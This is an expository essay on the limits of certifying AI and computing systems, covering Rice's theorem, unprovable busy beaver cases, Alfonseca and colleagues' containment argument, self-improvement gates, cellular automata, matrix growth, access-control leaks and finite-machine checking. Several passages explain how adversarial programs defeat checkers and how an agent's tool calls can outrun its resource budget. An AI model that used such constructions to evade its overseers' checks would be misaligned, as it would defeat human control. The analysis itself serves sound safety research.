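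Rice's theorem applies to every procedure that runs on a computer, so it gives no reason to hand the decision to a cleverer one. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* overstates the theorem when it argues that no purely computable extension can replace a component that makes semantic judgments, such as whether an output is correct. If that component runs on a computer, it is computable too. It may be right far more often than a simple checker, but it can't be right every time. Randomness doesn't help either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that flips coins, always finishes, and is right with a probability of at least two thirds in every case. It shows that a programmer could convert this gate into one that uses no coins and is always right. Because no such converted gate can exist, the coin-flipping gate can't exist.

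### Single cases that the standard axioms cannot settle

Although no single case is undecidable, a single case can be *unprovable*, meaning that a particular set of axioms contains no proof of the true answer. *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* (Michel, 2004) gives a short argument that such cases exist. If a set of axioms proved nothing false about machines, and proved of every machine that never halts that it never halts, two searches could run side by side. One would simulate all machines and list those that halt, and the other would go through all possible proofs and list the machines they show never halt. Every machine would eventually appear on one of the lists, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. So there must be a machine that runs forever without the axioms proving it. One of Michel's examples is a machine that searches for a proof that it will never halt,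 and halts if it finds one. It uses the same trick as Pérez-Acle's q.

The argument doesn't indicate how large such a machine has to be, and people have competed to build small ones. The usual design, like that of the 748-state machine, searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. By October 2026 the record had fallen to 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Much of the progress was recent and made with AI tools:

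| Date | States | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 19 August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
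| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The last three have computer-checked proofs, which their makers wrote with the help of AI models. Part of the reduction in states comes from replacing the usual axioms with a more compact theory that is consistent exactly when set theory is. For the 230-state machine, theHigherGeometer (2026) describes what looks like a single axiom schema, or template for axioms.

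By the count used earlier for busy beavers, a machine with 215 states takes about 4,200 bits to specify, or roughly half a kilobyte. The limit beyond which the standard axioms cannot prove any upper bound on the running time of halting programs is therefore at most a quarter of the 17,000 bits implied by the 748-state machine. It may be much lower. The five-state value has been proved, so the limit is at least six states, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. Whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts is unsolved, and the axioms may be unable to settle it, but nobody has shown this.

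An engineer could attach the 215-state machine to the start button, so that the button emits G + 1 units only if the machine halts. If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the gain is zero but the axioms cannot prove this. An overseer who trusts the axioms could still reasonably accept the bound by also assuming that they are consistent, which makes the proof easy.

What can be proved therefore depends on the axioms. On 16 November 2026 a contributor to bbchallenge used ChatGPT 6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reports. New Foundations cannot prove that this machine never halts, if it is consistent. The same work shows that New Foundations is no stronger than certain theories that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory can prove consistent, so Zermelo–Fraenkel set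 theory can prove that the machine never halts. The machine therefore doesn't break the record of 215 states. An overseer who demands certificates has to specify which axioms the certificates may use. Stronger axioms will certify more environments, but the overseer will have to take more on trust.

### Accepting only programs with a proof

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), is the best-known use of these ideas in AI safety. Given M and w, they consider a program that simulates M on w and harms people if the simulation halts. A procedure that could always determine whether a program will harm people would therefore decide the halting problem. This is the start button with an act of harm in place of G + 1 units. Pérez-Acle credits Alfonseca and colleagues with the construction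 behind the safe-opening result.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the most gifted people) will contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine can run, on inputs potentially as complex as the state of the world. They infer that strict containment would require simulating that program, and they call such a simulation infeasible in theory and in practice.

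One objection is that containment doesn't require deciding whether every program is safe. A designer can run only programs that come with a proof of safety and refuse the rest. The designer will lose the use of some safe programs, but nobody will be harmed. This objection succeeds against the claim in the paper's title, because the halting problem does not prevent anyone from building a particular system and proving that it stays contained.

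If a system will run any program in its input, and those programs can reach a harmful action, then some input makes the system do harm. A designer who requires proof that the system never does harm will have to reject it, because that claim is false. Whether a system could be useful without running arbitrary programs, or while running them with no access to anything harmful, is an open question that the halting problem doesn't answer.

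A designer who accepts only proved programs must also find some. Moser and colleagues study this task in a system that proposes updates to itself. They acknowledge that their first theorem, about a gate that must classify every update correctly, is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their second theorem is about a search procedure with an easier task. The procedure reads the code that generates the proposed updates and must return one improvement if there are any. It must always halt, and it must never return a program that is not an improvement.

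To defeat a given searcher, Moser and colleagues build a list with one special candidate, q, and fill the remaining places with copies of the current program. When q runs, it computes which program the searcher chooses from this list, then performs badly if that program is q and well otherwise. The searcher therefore either picks q, which is then no improvement, or misses the only improvement on the list.

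The same construction works for amplification if q exceeds the bound when chosen and every other program on the list exceeds it anyway. A cautious designer can therefore always avoid harm by refusing, but can't be sure of finding an acceptable program whenever one is offered. The proof assumes that the proposer can run the searcher's own code, which is reasonable for an adversary but unrealistic for an ordinary software supplier. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantee can be restored, relative to a bounded score, by limiting the evaluation and the number of proposals.

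### Agents that interact with their surroundings

Rice's theorem is about programs that compute an output from an input, whereas an agent exchanges observations and actions with its environment over time. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) extends the theorem to such agents. Majumdar calls a property of agents semantic if it depends only on how the agents interact with their environment, and argues that every non-trivial semantic property of "admissible" agents is undecidable. Majumdar mainly applies the result to whether an agent counts as generally intelligent, but it would also cover whether an agent's impact stays within G times its resources.

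The proof has a gap. Admissible agents must keep to a budget of computation, memory, time and tool calls, while Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop. The theorem's proof needs an agent that simulates M for as long as M runs before doing anything else, and such an agent would exceed the budget. Majumdar treats an interaction that exceeds its budget as a computation that runs forever, but a simulator can count the steps and report that the budget has run out. If the budget is fixed and there are finitely many tasks with computable scores, a tester can run the agent on every task and compute its scores.

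There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to drop the budget. Pérez-Acle's version of the theorem, which covers observable actions as well as final outputs, then applies with little change. The other is to let the budget grow with the task. An agent can then simulate M for n steps on the n-th task and misbehave if M has halted. Every run stays within budget, but whether the agent misbehaves on any task is still undecidable. For agents with a fixed budget, the conclusion doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

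A resource cap is meant to produce such agents, so the gap would help the overseer if the budget also covered every computation that the agent sets off. Majumdar's budget limits the number of tool calls, but one call can start a program on someone else's computer that may keep running long after the agent has used up its calls.

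## The same limits in physical models and access-control systems

Undecidability can appear even when the environment isn't described as a program. A physicist would describe it by a local law, an engineer by a set of matrices, and a security administrator by a table of permissions. For each description, mathematicians have proved that there is a question about how far a small change can spread that no procedure can always answer. How much this matters in practice varies considerably among the three.

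### Whether a distant change ever arrives

A cellular automaton is an infinite grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states. All the cells update at once at every tick. One fixed rule determines each cell's new state from the current states of the cells within distance r, called the rule's radius. A configuration assigns a state to every cell.

An automaton is *sensitive to initial conditions* if changes made arbitrarily far away can always affect what happens near the centre. Favereau and Salo (2025), in *Descriptive Complexity of Sensitivity of Cellular Automata*, use the standard definition. The distance between two configurations is d(x, y) = 2^(−k), where k is how far the nearest cell in which they differ lies from the centre. The automaton F is sensitive if there is an ε > 0 such that, for every configuration x and every δ > 0, some configuration y with d(x, y) < δ and some number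 of ticks n satisfy

d(Fⁿ(x), Fⁿ(y)) > ε

The initial difference can be as small as we like while the later difference exceeds ε, so the ratio between them has no finite bound. A system doesn't need to be a universal machine to behave this way. Under the rule "copy the state of the cell on the left", a change 1,000 cells to the left of the centre reaches it after 1,000 ticks, and the distance between the two configurations grows from 2^(−1000) to 1. But only one cell differs at any time, so the gain is one if we count changed cells. Sensitivity depends on whether a distant change reaches the centre, not on how many cells it changes.

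Favereau and Salo proved that deciding whether a one-dimensional automaton is sensitive is Π₂-complete. A Π₂ claim has the form "for every a there is a b such that something checkable holds", and its negation is a Σ₂ claim. Deciding whether an automaton is *not* sensitive is therefore exactly as hard as deciding whether a program lists only finitely many numbers, the problem behind the question of whether any amplification bound exists. No procedure can confirm every case of sensitivity, and none can confirm every case of its absence.

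The proof uses an older theorem by Petr Kůrka. A one-dimensional automaton fails to be sensitive exactly when some finite string of cells can act as a wall. Such a string contains a stretch at least as wide as the rule's radius whose future never depends on anything outside the string, so no influence can cross it. For any Turing machine M, Favereau and Salo design an automaton that works as follows:

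1. Markers divide the line of cells into blocks. Each block stores an input and runs its own copy of M on it.
2. A symbol moves back and forth within each block. It extends the block to the right when there is free space, and then restarts M on the stored input.
3. If M halts, its block erases itself and leaves blank cells.
4. A particle moves to the right through blank cells and disappears if it meets anything else.

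The restarts are necessary because a configuration may begin with M in the middle of a computation that it could never have reached from a proper start.

If M halts on every input, any finite string of cells surrounded by blanks eventually becomes blank. The rightmost block has unlimited free space to its right, so its copy of M eventually has enough room to finish, and the block erases itself. The next block then has free space and does the same, and so on through the string. A particle that starts far enough to the left arrives after the string has been erased and passes through. The presence or absence of that particle therefore affects cells far from where it started, so the automaton is sensitive.

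Suppose instead that M runs forever on some input, and that two blocks with that input sit side by side. The right-hand block never erases itself, so the left-hand block can never expand, and it never erases itself either. Together they form a wall, so the automaton is not sensitive. The automaton is therefore sensitive exactly when M halts on every input, which is equivalent to Pérez-Acle's requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. For example, Favereau and Salo built an automaton that is sensitive exactly when there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two.

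In two or more dimensions, deciding whether an automaton is sensitive is harder still, at level Σ₃. On a line, two copies of a wall can enclose a region of any size, but in a plane, influence can go around a small obstacle. A two-dimensional automaton fails to be sensitive only if it allows arbitrarily large protected regions. In Favereau and Salo's construction, M runs on a tape bent into a closed rectangular loop, and the loop's length determines the input. The loop vanishes if M halts and otherwise shields its interior forever. The automaton is sensitive exactly when M halts on all but finitely many inputs.

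Restricting the rule can make the question decidable. In a *group* automaton, the states combine like hours on a clock face, and the rule respects that operation, for example by adding the states of neighbouring cells. *Decidability and Characterization of Expansivity for Group Cellular Automata* (2025) lists sensitivity as decidable for these automata in any number of dimensions.

### How fast influence spreads

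The blocks in this proof erase themselves, which destroys information about the past. This cannot happen in a *reversible* automaton, because every configuration has exactly one predecessor. Sensitivity is also undecidable for reversible one-dimensional automata, but Favereau and Salo leave open exactly how hard the problem is. Kopra (2020), in *On computing the Lyapunov exponents of reversible cellular automata*, studied how fast a changed cell's influence can travel.

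Let s(n) be the smallest distance such that, in any configuration, changes more than s(n) cells to the left of the centre cannot affect the centre or anything to its right within n ticks. As n grows, s(n)/n approaches a limit, which is the greatest speed, in cells per tick, at which influence can keep moving to the right. Kopra proved that no algorithm can tell whether this speed is exactly 2 or at most 5/3, even when given only reversible automata for which one of the two holds. An estimate accurate to within 0.1 would distinguish the two cases, so no algorithm can produce such estimates for every reversible automaton.

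Kopra's construction has a particle that moves right at two cells per tick over a background that is a reversible automaton. The particle keeps this speed only while the background beneath it stays in certain permitted states. Otherwise it drops a wall, turns back at one cell per tick, and has to return before it can continue. The speed is 2 if some background lets the particle run forever; if none does, the interruptions come often enough to keep the speed at or below 5/3. It is undecidable whether such a background exists. Kopra derives this from the problem of determining whether a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane with all touching edges matching.

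The rule's radius still limits how far a change can spread. A cell's new state depends only on cells within distance r, so a change can spread at most r cells per tick in each direction. On a line, changing one cell can therefore affect at most 2rt + 1 cells after t ticks, which is 2,001 cells for a radius of 1 and 1,000 ticks. This limit is easy to certify, and it holds even if the automaton is a universal machine, because it doesn't depend on what the cells compute. But it is crude, because it keeps growing with time and the 2,001 cells may include everything the overseer cares about.

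Kopra calculated the speed exactly for some automata, including one whose average speed is well below its maximum. Its cells hold the digits of a number in base 6, and each tick multiplies the number by 3. The numbers 7 and 8 are 11 and 12 in base 6, so they differ only in the last digit. The next three ticks turn them into 33 and 40, then 143 and 200, then 513 and 1000. The difference moves one digit to the left per tick, and it can do so for as long as we like if we start from larger pairs of the form 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ. Averaged over random digits, the speed is only log₆ 3, or about 0.61 digits per tick, so measurements on random inputs would underestimate the top speed by more than a third.

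Similar results exist for models with continuous motion. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a ball bouncing off fixed walls can simulate a universal machine, so no algorithm can decide in general whether the ball will ever reach a given region. The paper requires the motion itself to do the computing, because undecidability could otherwise come from hiding the answer in the description of the table. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) shows the same for certain steady flows of a viscous fluid. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system with polynomial equations of motion always settles to rest. These models all exclude random disturbances and allow unlimited time.

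### Products of two matrices

Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that it is undecidable whether all products of two given matrices share a common bound. This question is closer to what engineers mean by gain. If there is such a bound, an outsider who picks one of the two matrices at every tick can magnify a plant's state by at most a fixed factor.

Checking each matrix by itself isn't enough. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the matrices are

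A = [0 2; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 2 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0), and B replaces it with (0, 2x). If the outsider chooses A twice in a row, the state becomes (0, 0) and stays there, and the same is true of B. But if the outsider alternates, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and after 20 ticks the disturbance is 1,048,576 times its original size.

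Blondel and Tsitsiklis derive their theorem from a question about *probabilistic finite automata*. Such a device has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. Each letter moves it between states at random, with probabilities given by a matrix. It is undecidable whether any string leaves the device in an accepting state with probability above one half. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, credits the first proof to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, and shows that the problem remains undecidable for one fixed device with 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary.

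To turn this into a question about growth, Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix. It discards all the probability outside the accepting states, returns the rest to the starting position, and doubles it. If some string leads to acceptance with probability 0.6, then reading the string and applying the extra matrix multiplies the total by 1.2. After 100 repetitions the total has grown by a factor of about 83 million, and further repetitions increase it without limit. If no string leads to acceptance with probability above one half, no such cycle can increase the total, so all products are bounded. A standard construction then encodes all the matrices in just two.

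Although boundedness is undecidable, an engineer can still approximate the long-run growth per tick, ρ, as closely as desired. For each length t, the engineer computes all products of t matrices and gets two bounds:

- An upper bound is the most that any of these products can magnify a state, converted to growth per tick by taking the t-th root.
- A lower bound is the growth per tick from repeating one of these products forever.

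As t increases, the two bounds converge to ρ. In the example, ρ is exactly 2, because no single tick can more than double the length of the state and alternating achieves this limit. Blondel and Tsitsiklis call ρ uncomputable in the sense that no algorithm can always tell whether ρ is at most 1.

If ρ is above 1, the lower bound eventually exceeds 1, which proves the products are unbounded. If ρ is below 1, the upper bound eventually falls below 1, which proves they are bounded. The procedure never reaches an answer only when ρ is exactly 1. In that case the products may be bounded or they may grow slowly, as they do with the single matrix [1 1; 0 1], which adds y to x at every tick.

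So the undecidability comes entirely from borderline cases, and an engineer who insists on a safety margin can avoid it. Even without a margin, an upper bound is useful over a limited time. If no product of 50 matrices magnifies the state by more than 1.001^50, then no product of 1,000 magnifies it by more than 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. The more serious obstacle is computing time. With two matrices there are about 10^15 products of length 50, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite a proof that no approximation method runs in polynomial time unless P = NP. If all the entries are whole numbers, however, boundedness is decidable.

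Engineers usually want a plant to return to rest after any disturbance, which requires ρ to be strictly less than 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm can always decide this. The *finiteness conjecture*, that some finite product always achieves the maximum growth rate, would have implied that one can. *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems* (2026) recounts that Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse refuted the conjecture in 2002.

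Kopra's result is stronger in one respect, because it rules out even a rough estimate. An overseer can still compute upper bounds on the speed, since s(n)/n is never below the true speed and can be found for any given n by checking finitely many strings of cells. These bounds converge to the true speed, but no computable lower bounds do, because combining them with the upper bounds would give an estimate. The overseer can therefore eventually confirm any ceiling that is higher than the true speed, but without ever learning how much higher it is. For a proposed limit on a program's gain, an overseer can instead confirm every violation but not every case of compliance.

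### Who can acquire a right

The problem also arises in computer security, where a user about to share a file may want to know who else could end up with access to it. Sharing the file is a small action, but its consequences depend on everything other users can do afterwards.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a computer's permissions as an *access matrix*, with a row for every subject (a user or a running process) and a column for every object (a file or another subject). Each entry lists the subject's rights over the object. Users change the matrix through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights, then carries out a short list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. Commands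 contain no loops or branches, and Harrison and colleagues deliberately left general-purpose computation out of the model.

They asked whether, from a given starting matrix, any sequence of commands can put a particular right into an entry that lacked it. They proved this undecidable by making the matrix imitate a Turing machine:

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
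| The symbol in the cell | A right that the subject has over itself |
| The machine is at this cell, in state q | A further right, q, that the subject has over itself |
| One cell is immediately to the left of another | The first subject has the right "own" over the second |
| The last cell used so far | The subject has the right "end" over itself |
| A rule of the machine | A command |

Suppose a machine in state q that reads X must write Y, move left and enter state p. The command for this rule applies to two subjects, s and s′. It checks that s owns s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives s′ the right Y over itself, and gives s the right p over itself. If the machine moves right past the last cell, a command creates a new subject to extend the tape. At most one command can change the matrix at any moment, so the users can only carry out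 the machine's computation step by step. The right for the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state.

If the machine is universal, this gives one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can judge every starting matrix. The computing power comes from the order in which users can apply simple commands, so an administrator can't rule it out by checking that each command is harmless on its own.

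Harrison and colleagues also found a decidable case, in which every command performs a single operation. Such a command can't create a subject and also give it rights, so new subjects all start out alike, and creating several is no more useful than creating one. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right. With g rights, S subjects and O objects (including the subjects), the limit is g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands, or 1,011,011 for 10 rights, 100 subjects and 1,000 objects.

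In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found a mistake in this proof, which several textbooks had reproduced. The proof assumes that leaking a right never requires deleting or destroying anything. But suppose the only subject already has the right r over itself, and one command deletes r while another adds it. By the 1976 definition, adding r counts as a leak only if the entry doesn't contain r at that moment, so someone has to delete it first. Tripunitara and Li's corrected proof allows for such steps. In the same example the limit rises by only about 1%, to 1,024,044, and the problem is still decidable. They also argue that a leak should instead mean that a right can appear in an entry that lacked it at the start, and show that the problem is undecidable in general under this definition too.

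Single-operation commands are too restrictive for most real systems, since even creating a file normally means creating it and making someone its owner. A more useful decidable case appeared in the same year. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 in which security is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. This is the *take-grant model*, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes as a response to the undecidability result. It draws permissions as a network of arrows between subjects and objects, and fixes four rules for changing them:

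- Take: if x has the right "take" over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the right "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has.

If the network contains only subjects, p can acquire a right over q exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that subject to p. The arrows can point either way, because two cooperating users can pass a right in either direction between them. Suppose Ann can take from Bob, and Bob wants Ann's right to read a file. Bob creates a folder and gets take and grant rights over it. Ann takes the grant right over the folder from Bob and uses it to give the folder her right to read the file. Bob then takes that right from the folder.

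When the network includes passive objects such as files, the conditions are more complicated, but a program can still check them in time proportional to the number of subjects, objects and arrows. These conditions assume that everyone cooperates. Snyder also gives conditions for theft, in which nobody who already has the right agrees to grant it. Bishop notes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that the test for sharing takes linear time even if users can create any number of new objects. Unlimited creation therefore doesn't by itself make the question undecidable, and a designer can still allow it by choosing the rules carefully.

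Forbidding creation altogether also makes the question decidable, because the matrix then has finitely many possible states and a program could in principle explore them all. But Harrison and colleagues proved that this version is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Ten subjects, ten objects and five rights allow 2^500 matrices, or about 10^150.

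## The reply that real machines and physical resources are finite

The arguments for unlimited gain require a machine that never runs out of memory, time or power, and no such machine exists. A real computer has a fixed number of bits and therefore finitely many possible states, so a program could in principle answer any question about the computer's behavior by checking them all. The computer's effects are also physically limited, because it can operate only the machinery that exists, that machinery can use only the energy available, and no signal travels faster than light. On this view, the arguments against a bound apply only to an idealised machine, and people who oversee real equipment can ignore them.

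The reply is correct about infinite gain, because that argument assumes a machine can run without limit, and no physical device can. But an overseer also needs to know how large the finite bound is and how much work it takes to find it.

### Checking a machine state by state

Suppose a device has m bits of state, counting everything that affects what it does next. Suppose also that it receives no further input and does nothing at random. An overseer can then find out whether its effects ever exceed a proposed limit:

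1. Simulate the device for 2^m steps and add up its effects.
2. If it has halted, the total is final.
3. If it is still running, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. Another 2^m steps will show whether the cycle produces any effect.

If the cycle produces an effect, the total eventually passes any limit. Finite memory therefore makes the question decidable but doesn't make the gain finite. A device with a single state can print 1s forever if someone keeps supplying paper and power. Finite memory does limit the length of a run that halts, which can't exceed 2^m steps. Unlike the busy beaver function, which outgrows every computable function, this limit is easy to compute.

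This limit is very large, though. A device with 64 bits of state has about 1.8 × 10^19 states, and checking them at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years. A device with 1,024 bytes of memory, enough for a few short paragraphs of text, has about 10^2466 states.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, acknowledge that real computers are finite, but argue that checking one takes a much bigger computer. That computer would need a still bigger one to check it, so there is always a computer that nobody has checked. "Much bigger" overstates the memory required, since the procedure above needs m bits to hold the simulated device's state and about m more to count steps.

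The calculation needs a manageable amount of memory even if an outsider can send the device new input at every step. In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez (2023) use a method known from Savitch's theorem. To find out whether the device can get from state A to state B within 2^t steps, the method tries every possible halfway state C and checks whether the device can get from A to C, and from C to B, within 2^(t−1) steps each. These checks nest about m levels deep and each level stores a few states, so the memory needed is proportional to m². For the 1,024-byte device this is about 8 megabytes, times a small constant, which would fit on an old phone, although the phone would never finish the calculation.

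Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a complete check takes about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. At a billion steps per second, 2^80 steps would take 38 million years, though a supercomputer doing 10^18 steps per second would take two weeks. This target is very restrictive for an AI model. A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation on an input of L bits has 2^L possible inputs, so checking each one within 2^80 steps would limit the input to at most 80 bits, or ten characters of text.

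Melo and colleagues also point out that a language model that always stops after a fixed number of steps can lose this guarantee when someone runs it in a loop as an agent. The loop also makes m harder to count, because if the agent can save files or call other computers, m has to include their memory too.

### Why a deadline doesn't make checking fast

Most real systems stop a program after some time. With a deadline of T steps, every question about the program's behavior is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can save time on every program by reading the code instead and still always be right.

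Suppose a checker D receives the text of a program and the number T, and always answers correctly whether the program opens the safe within T steps. Now write a program d that does the following:

1. It runs D on d's own text and the number T.
2. If D answers that d keeps the safe shut, d opens it.
3. If D answers that d opens the safe, d stops without opening it.

If D answered early enough for d to act before the deadline, its answer would be wrong in both cases. Since D is always right, it must answer too late for d to act. D therefore needs about T steps to judge d, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. The same proof works for amplification if d emits G + 1 units when D answers that its gain is at most G.

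The program d is short even though it has to contain T, because a deadline of a billion billion steps takes only 60 bits in binary. So no checker that is always right can finish in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of bits in T.

Pérez-Acle also built these programs for eight checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the whole period was right every time. One of the others simulated half the period and returned its answer after T/2 + 1 steps. The program written against it opened the safe two steps later, well before all but the shortest deadlines.

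In the worst case, then, an infallible check takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox (an environment where it can do no damage) until the deadline. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. The theorem doesn't cover average running time, so a checker could still be fast on nearly all the programs it receives.

Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to finite machines by setting the deadline T to 2^m steps, where m is the number of bits of state in the program being checked. A program that hasn't opened the safe by then never will, so a check up to that deadline covers all time. By the theorem, any checker that is never wrong about this deadline takes on the order of 2^m steps on some program whose length in bits is only proportional to m.

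This corollary does not prove that the hard program fits on an m-bit device. The program's text is short, but it has to run the checker, which may take more than m bits of memory. For programs that do fit, Pérez-Acle proves that an infallible checker must use more than about m bits of memory, because otherwise d would fit on the device and defeat it.

Nobody has proved that checking every m-bit device takes close to 2^m steps. The halfway-state method solves this problem with memory polynomial in m, so the problem is in the class PSPACE. A proof that it needs exponential time would therefore also show that PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which complexity theorists believe but haven't proved. Checking finite devices very probably takes an enormous amount of time in the worst case, but this rests on a conjecture, unlike the theorem about deadlines.

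### Finite machines of every size

A manufacturer might want one certificate to cover a range of products, including models with more memory than any built so far. Each model is finite, but whether the certificate holds for all of them can still be undecidable.

For example, the start button that simulates a machine M and emits G + 1 units if M halts could be made as a product range, with one version for each memory size of n bits. A version that runs out of memory stops and emits nothing. For any given n, an overseer can determine the gain by checking every state. But the gain is at most G for every n exactly when M never halts, because a run that halts uses finite memory and will fit once n is large enough. So no procedure can confirm the bound for every such product range that satisfies it.

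Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which first-order sentences are true in all finite structures. This is the general result behind the point above, and it is known as Trakhtenbrot's theorem. A first-order sentence, such as "Every computer has a link to another computer", is built from named relations using "for every object", "there is an object", "and", "or" and "not". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with a specification of which relations hold between them.

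The proof represents a computation as a structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) does this with relations for the machine's state at time t, the position of its head at time t, and the symbol in cell p at time t. For any machine M, a single sentence can state that the grid of times and cells is properly ordered, that M starts correctly, that each moment follows from the last by M's rules, and that M halts. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts. Its negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every such M.

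Gumbau Mezquita uses the theorem to argue against Melo and colleagues' proposal to build AI systems that are finite and always halt. These restrictions make each fixed configuration checkable, but a self-improving system may move to a configuration that nobody has checked. A certificate of safety issued in advance would have to cover all finite configurations, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can provide one.

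Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about the whole class of first-order sentences, so it doesn't show that any particular safety requirement is impossible to certify. As with Rice's theorem, a designer may still find a proof for one requirement and one design. The theorem also applies only when there is no limit on size. If an overseer can stop a system from acquiring more than a fixed amount of memory, only finitely many configurations remain, and the obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to check them.

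Gumbau Mezquita also argues that, if P and PSPACE differ, some requirements on a fixed finite system have no checking procedure faster than exponential. This doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. A procedure that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than any polynomial but still much faster than exponential. For n = 1,000, it takes about 10^30 steps, while 2^n is about 10^301.

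### Energy, matter and the speed of light

An overseer can use physical limits to bound an action's effects without checking any programs. According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 1.7 × 10^18 joules. If a keystroke takes one joule and the overseer counts only electricity used in data centres, one keystroke that year had a gain of at most about 1.7 × 10^18.

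This bound is trivial. To guarantee a ceiling of 1 megajoule with this value of γ, the overseer would have to limit the agent to about half a trillionth of a joule, which isn't enough to press a key. The total of 1.7 × 10^18 joules is also the same whether the agent presses one key or a million, so it isn't really an amplification bound and belongs in β, with γ equal to zero. Halving the agent's budget therefore doesn't lower the ceiling. A supply limit is useful only when the supply is small, as it is for a device that runs on one battery and controls nothing else.

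The speed of light also limits how far an action's effects can spread in a given time, much as a cellular automaton's radius does. But light could travel halfway round the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so over any longer period this limit rules out no place on the planet. If an overseer measures impact in lost money or deleted records, limits on energy and distance do little to bound it, since deleting a record takes almost no energy.

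Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) notes that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical device to perform one logical operation. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that this kind of limit would allow a one-kilogram computer about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, if it could devote all the energy in its mass to computing.

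That number is useless as a bound on what a program might do. It is more useful as a limit on what an overseer can check, because the overseer has to obey the same physics. If Lloyd's computer could check one state per operation, then in a year it could check every state of a device with 193 bits, or about 24 bytes. Checking every state of an ordinary computer is therefore physically impossible, so any practical certificate has to come from a proof that covers many states at once.

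### Whether noise removes the difficulty

Some researchers have suspected that undecidability in physical models depends on unrealistic precision. The usual way to make a simple physical system imitate a Turing machine is to store the whole tape in the digits of one or two numbers. Multiplying a number by 2 moves its binary digits one place to the left, which imitates moving along the tape. But it also doubles any error, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 moves. In a real system, noise would soon destroy the computation.

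Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, describe a folklore conjecture that undecidability never occurs in "real" systems for this reason. To study it, they allow an error smaller than ε at every step and ask which states the system can then reach. They call a system robust if, for every state it can't reach without errors, there is some ε > 0 at which it still can't reach that state.

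They proved that reachability is decidable for several kinds of robust system. Blanc and Bournez extend the result to a wider class, and their proof amounts to running two searches in parallel. The first simulates the exact system and succeeds if it reaches the target state. The second divides the state space into small patches, draws an arrow from one patch to another if a step with a small error might lead there, and looks for a path to the target. If it finds a path, it tries again with smaller patches. If there is no path, the target is unreachable and the search succeeds. In a robust system, one of the two searches always succeeds.

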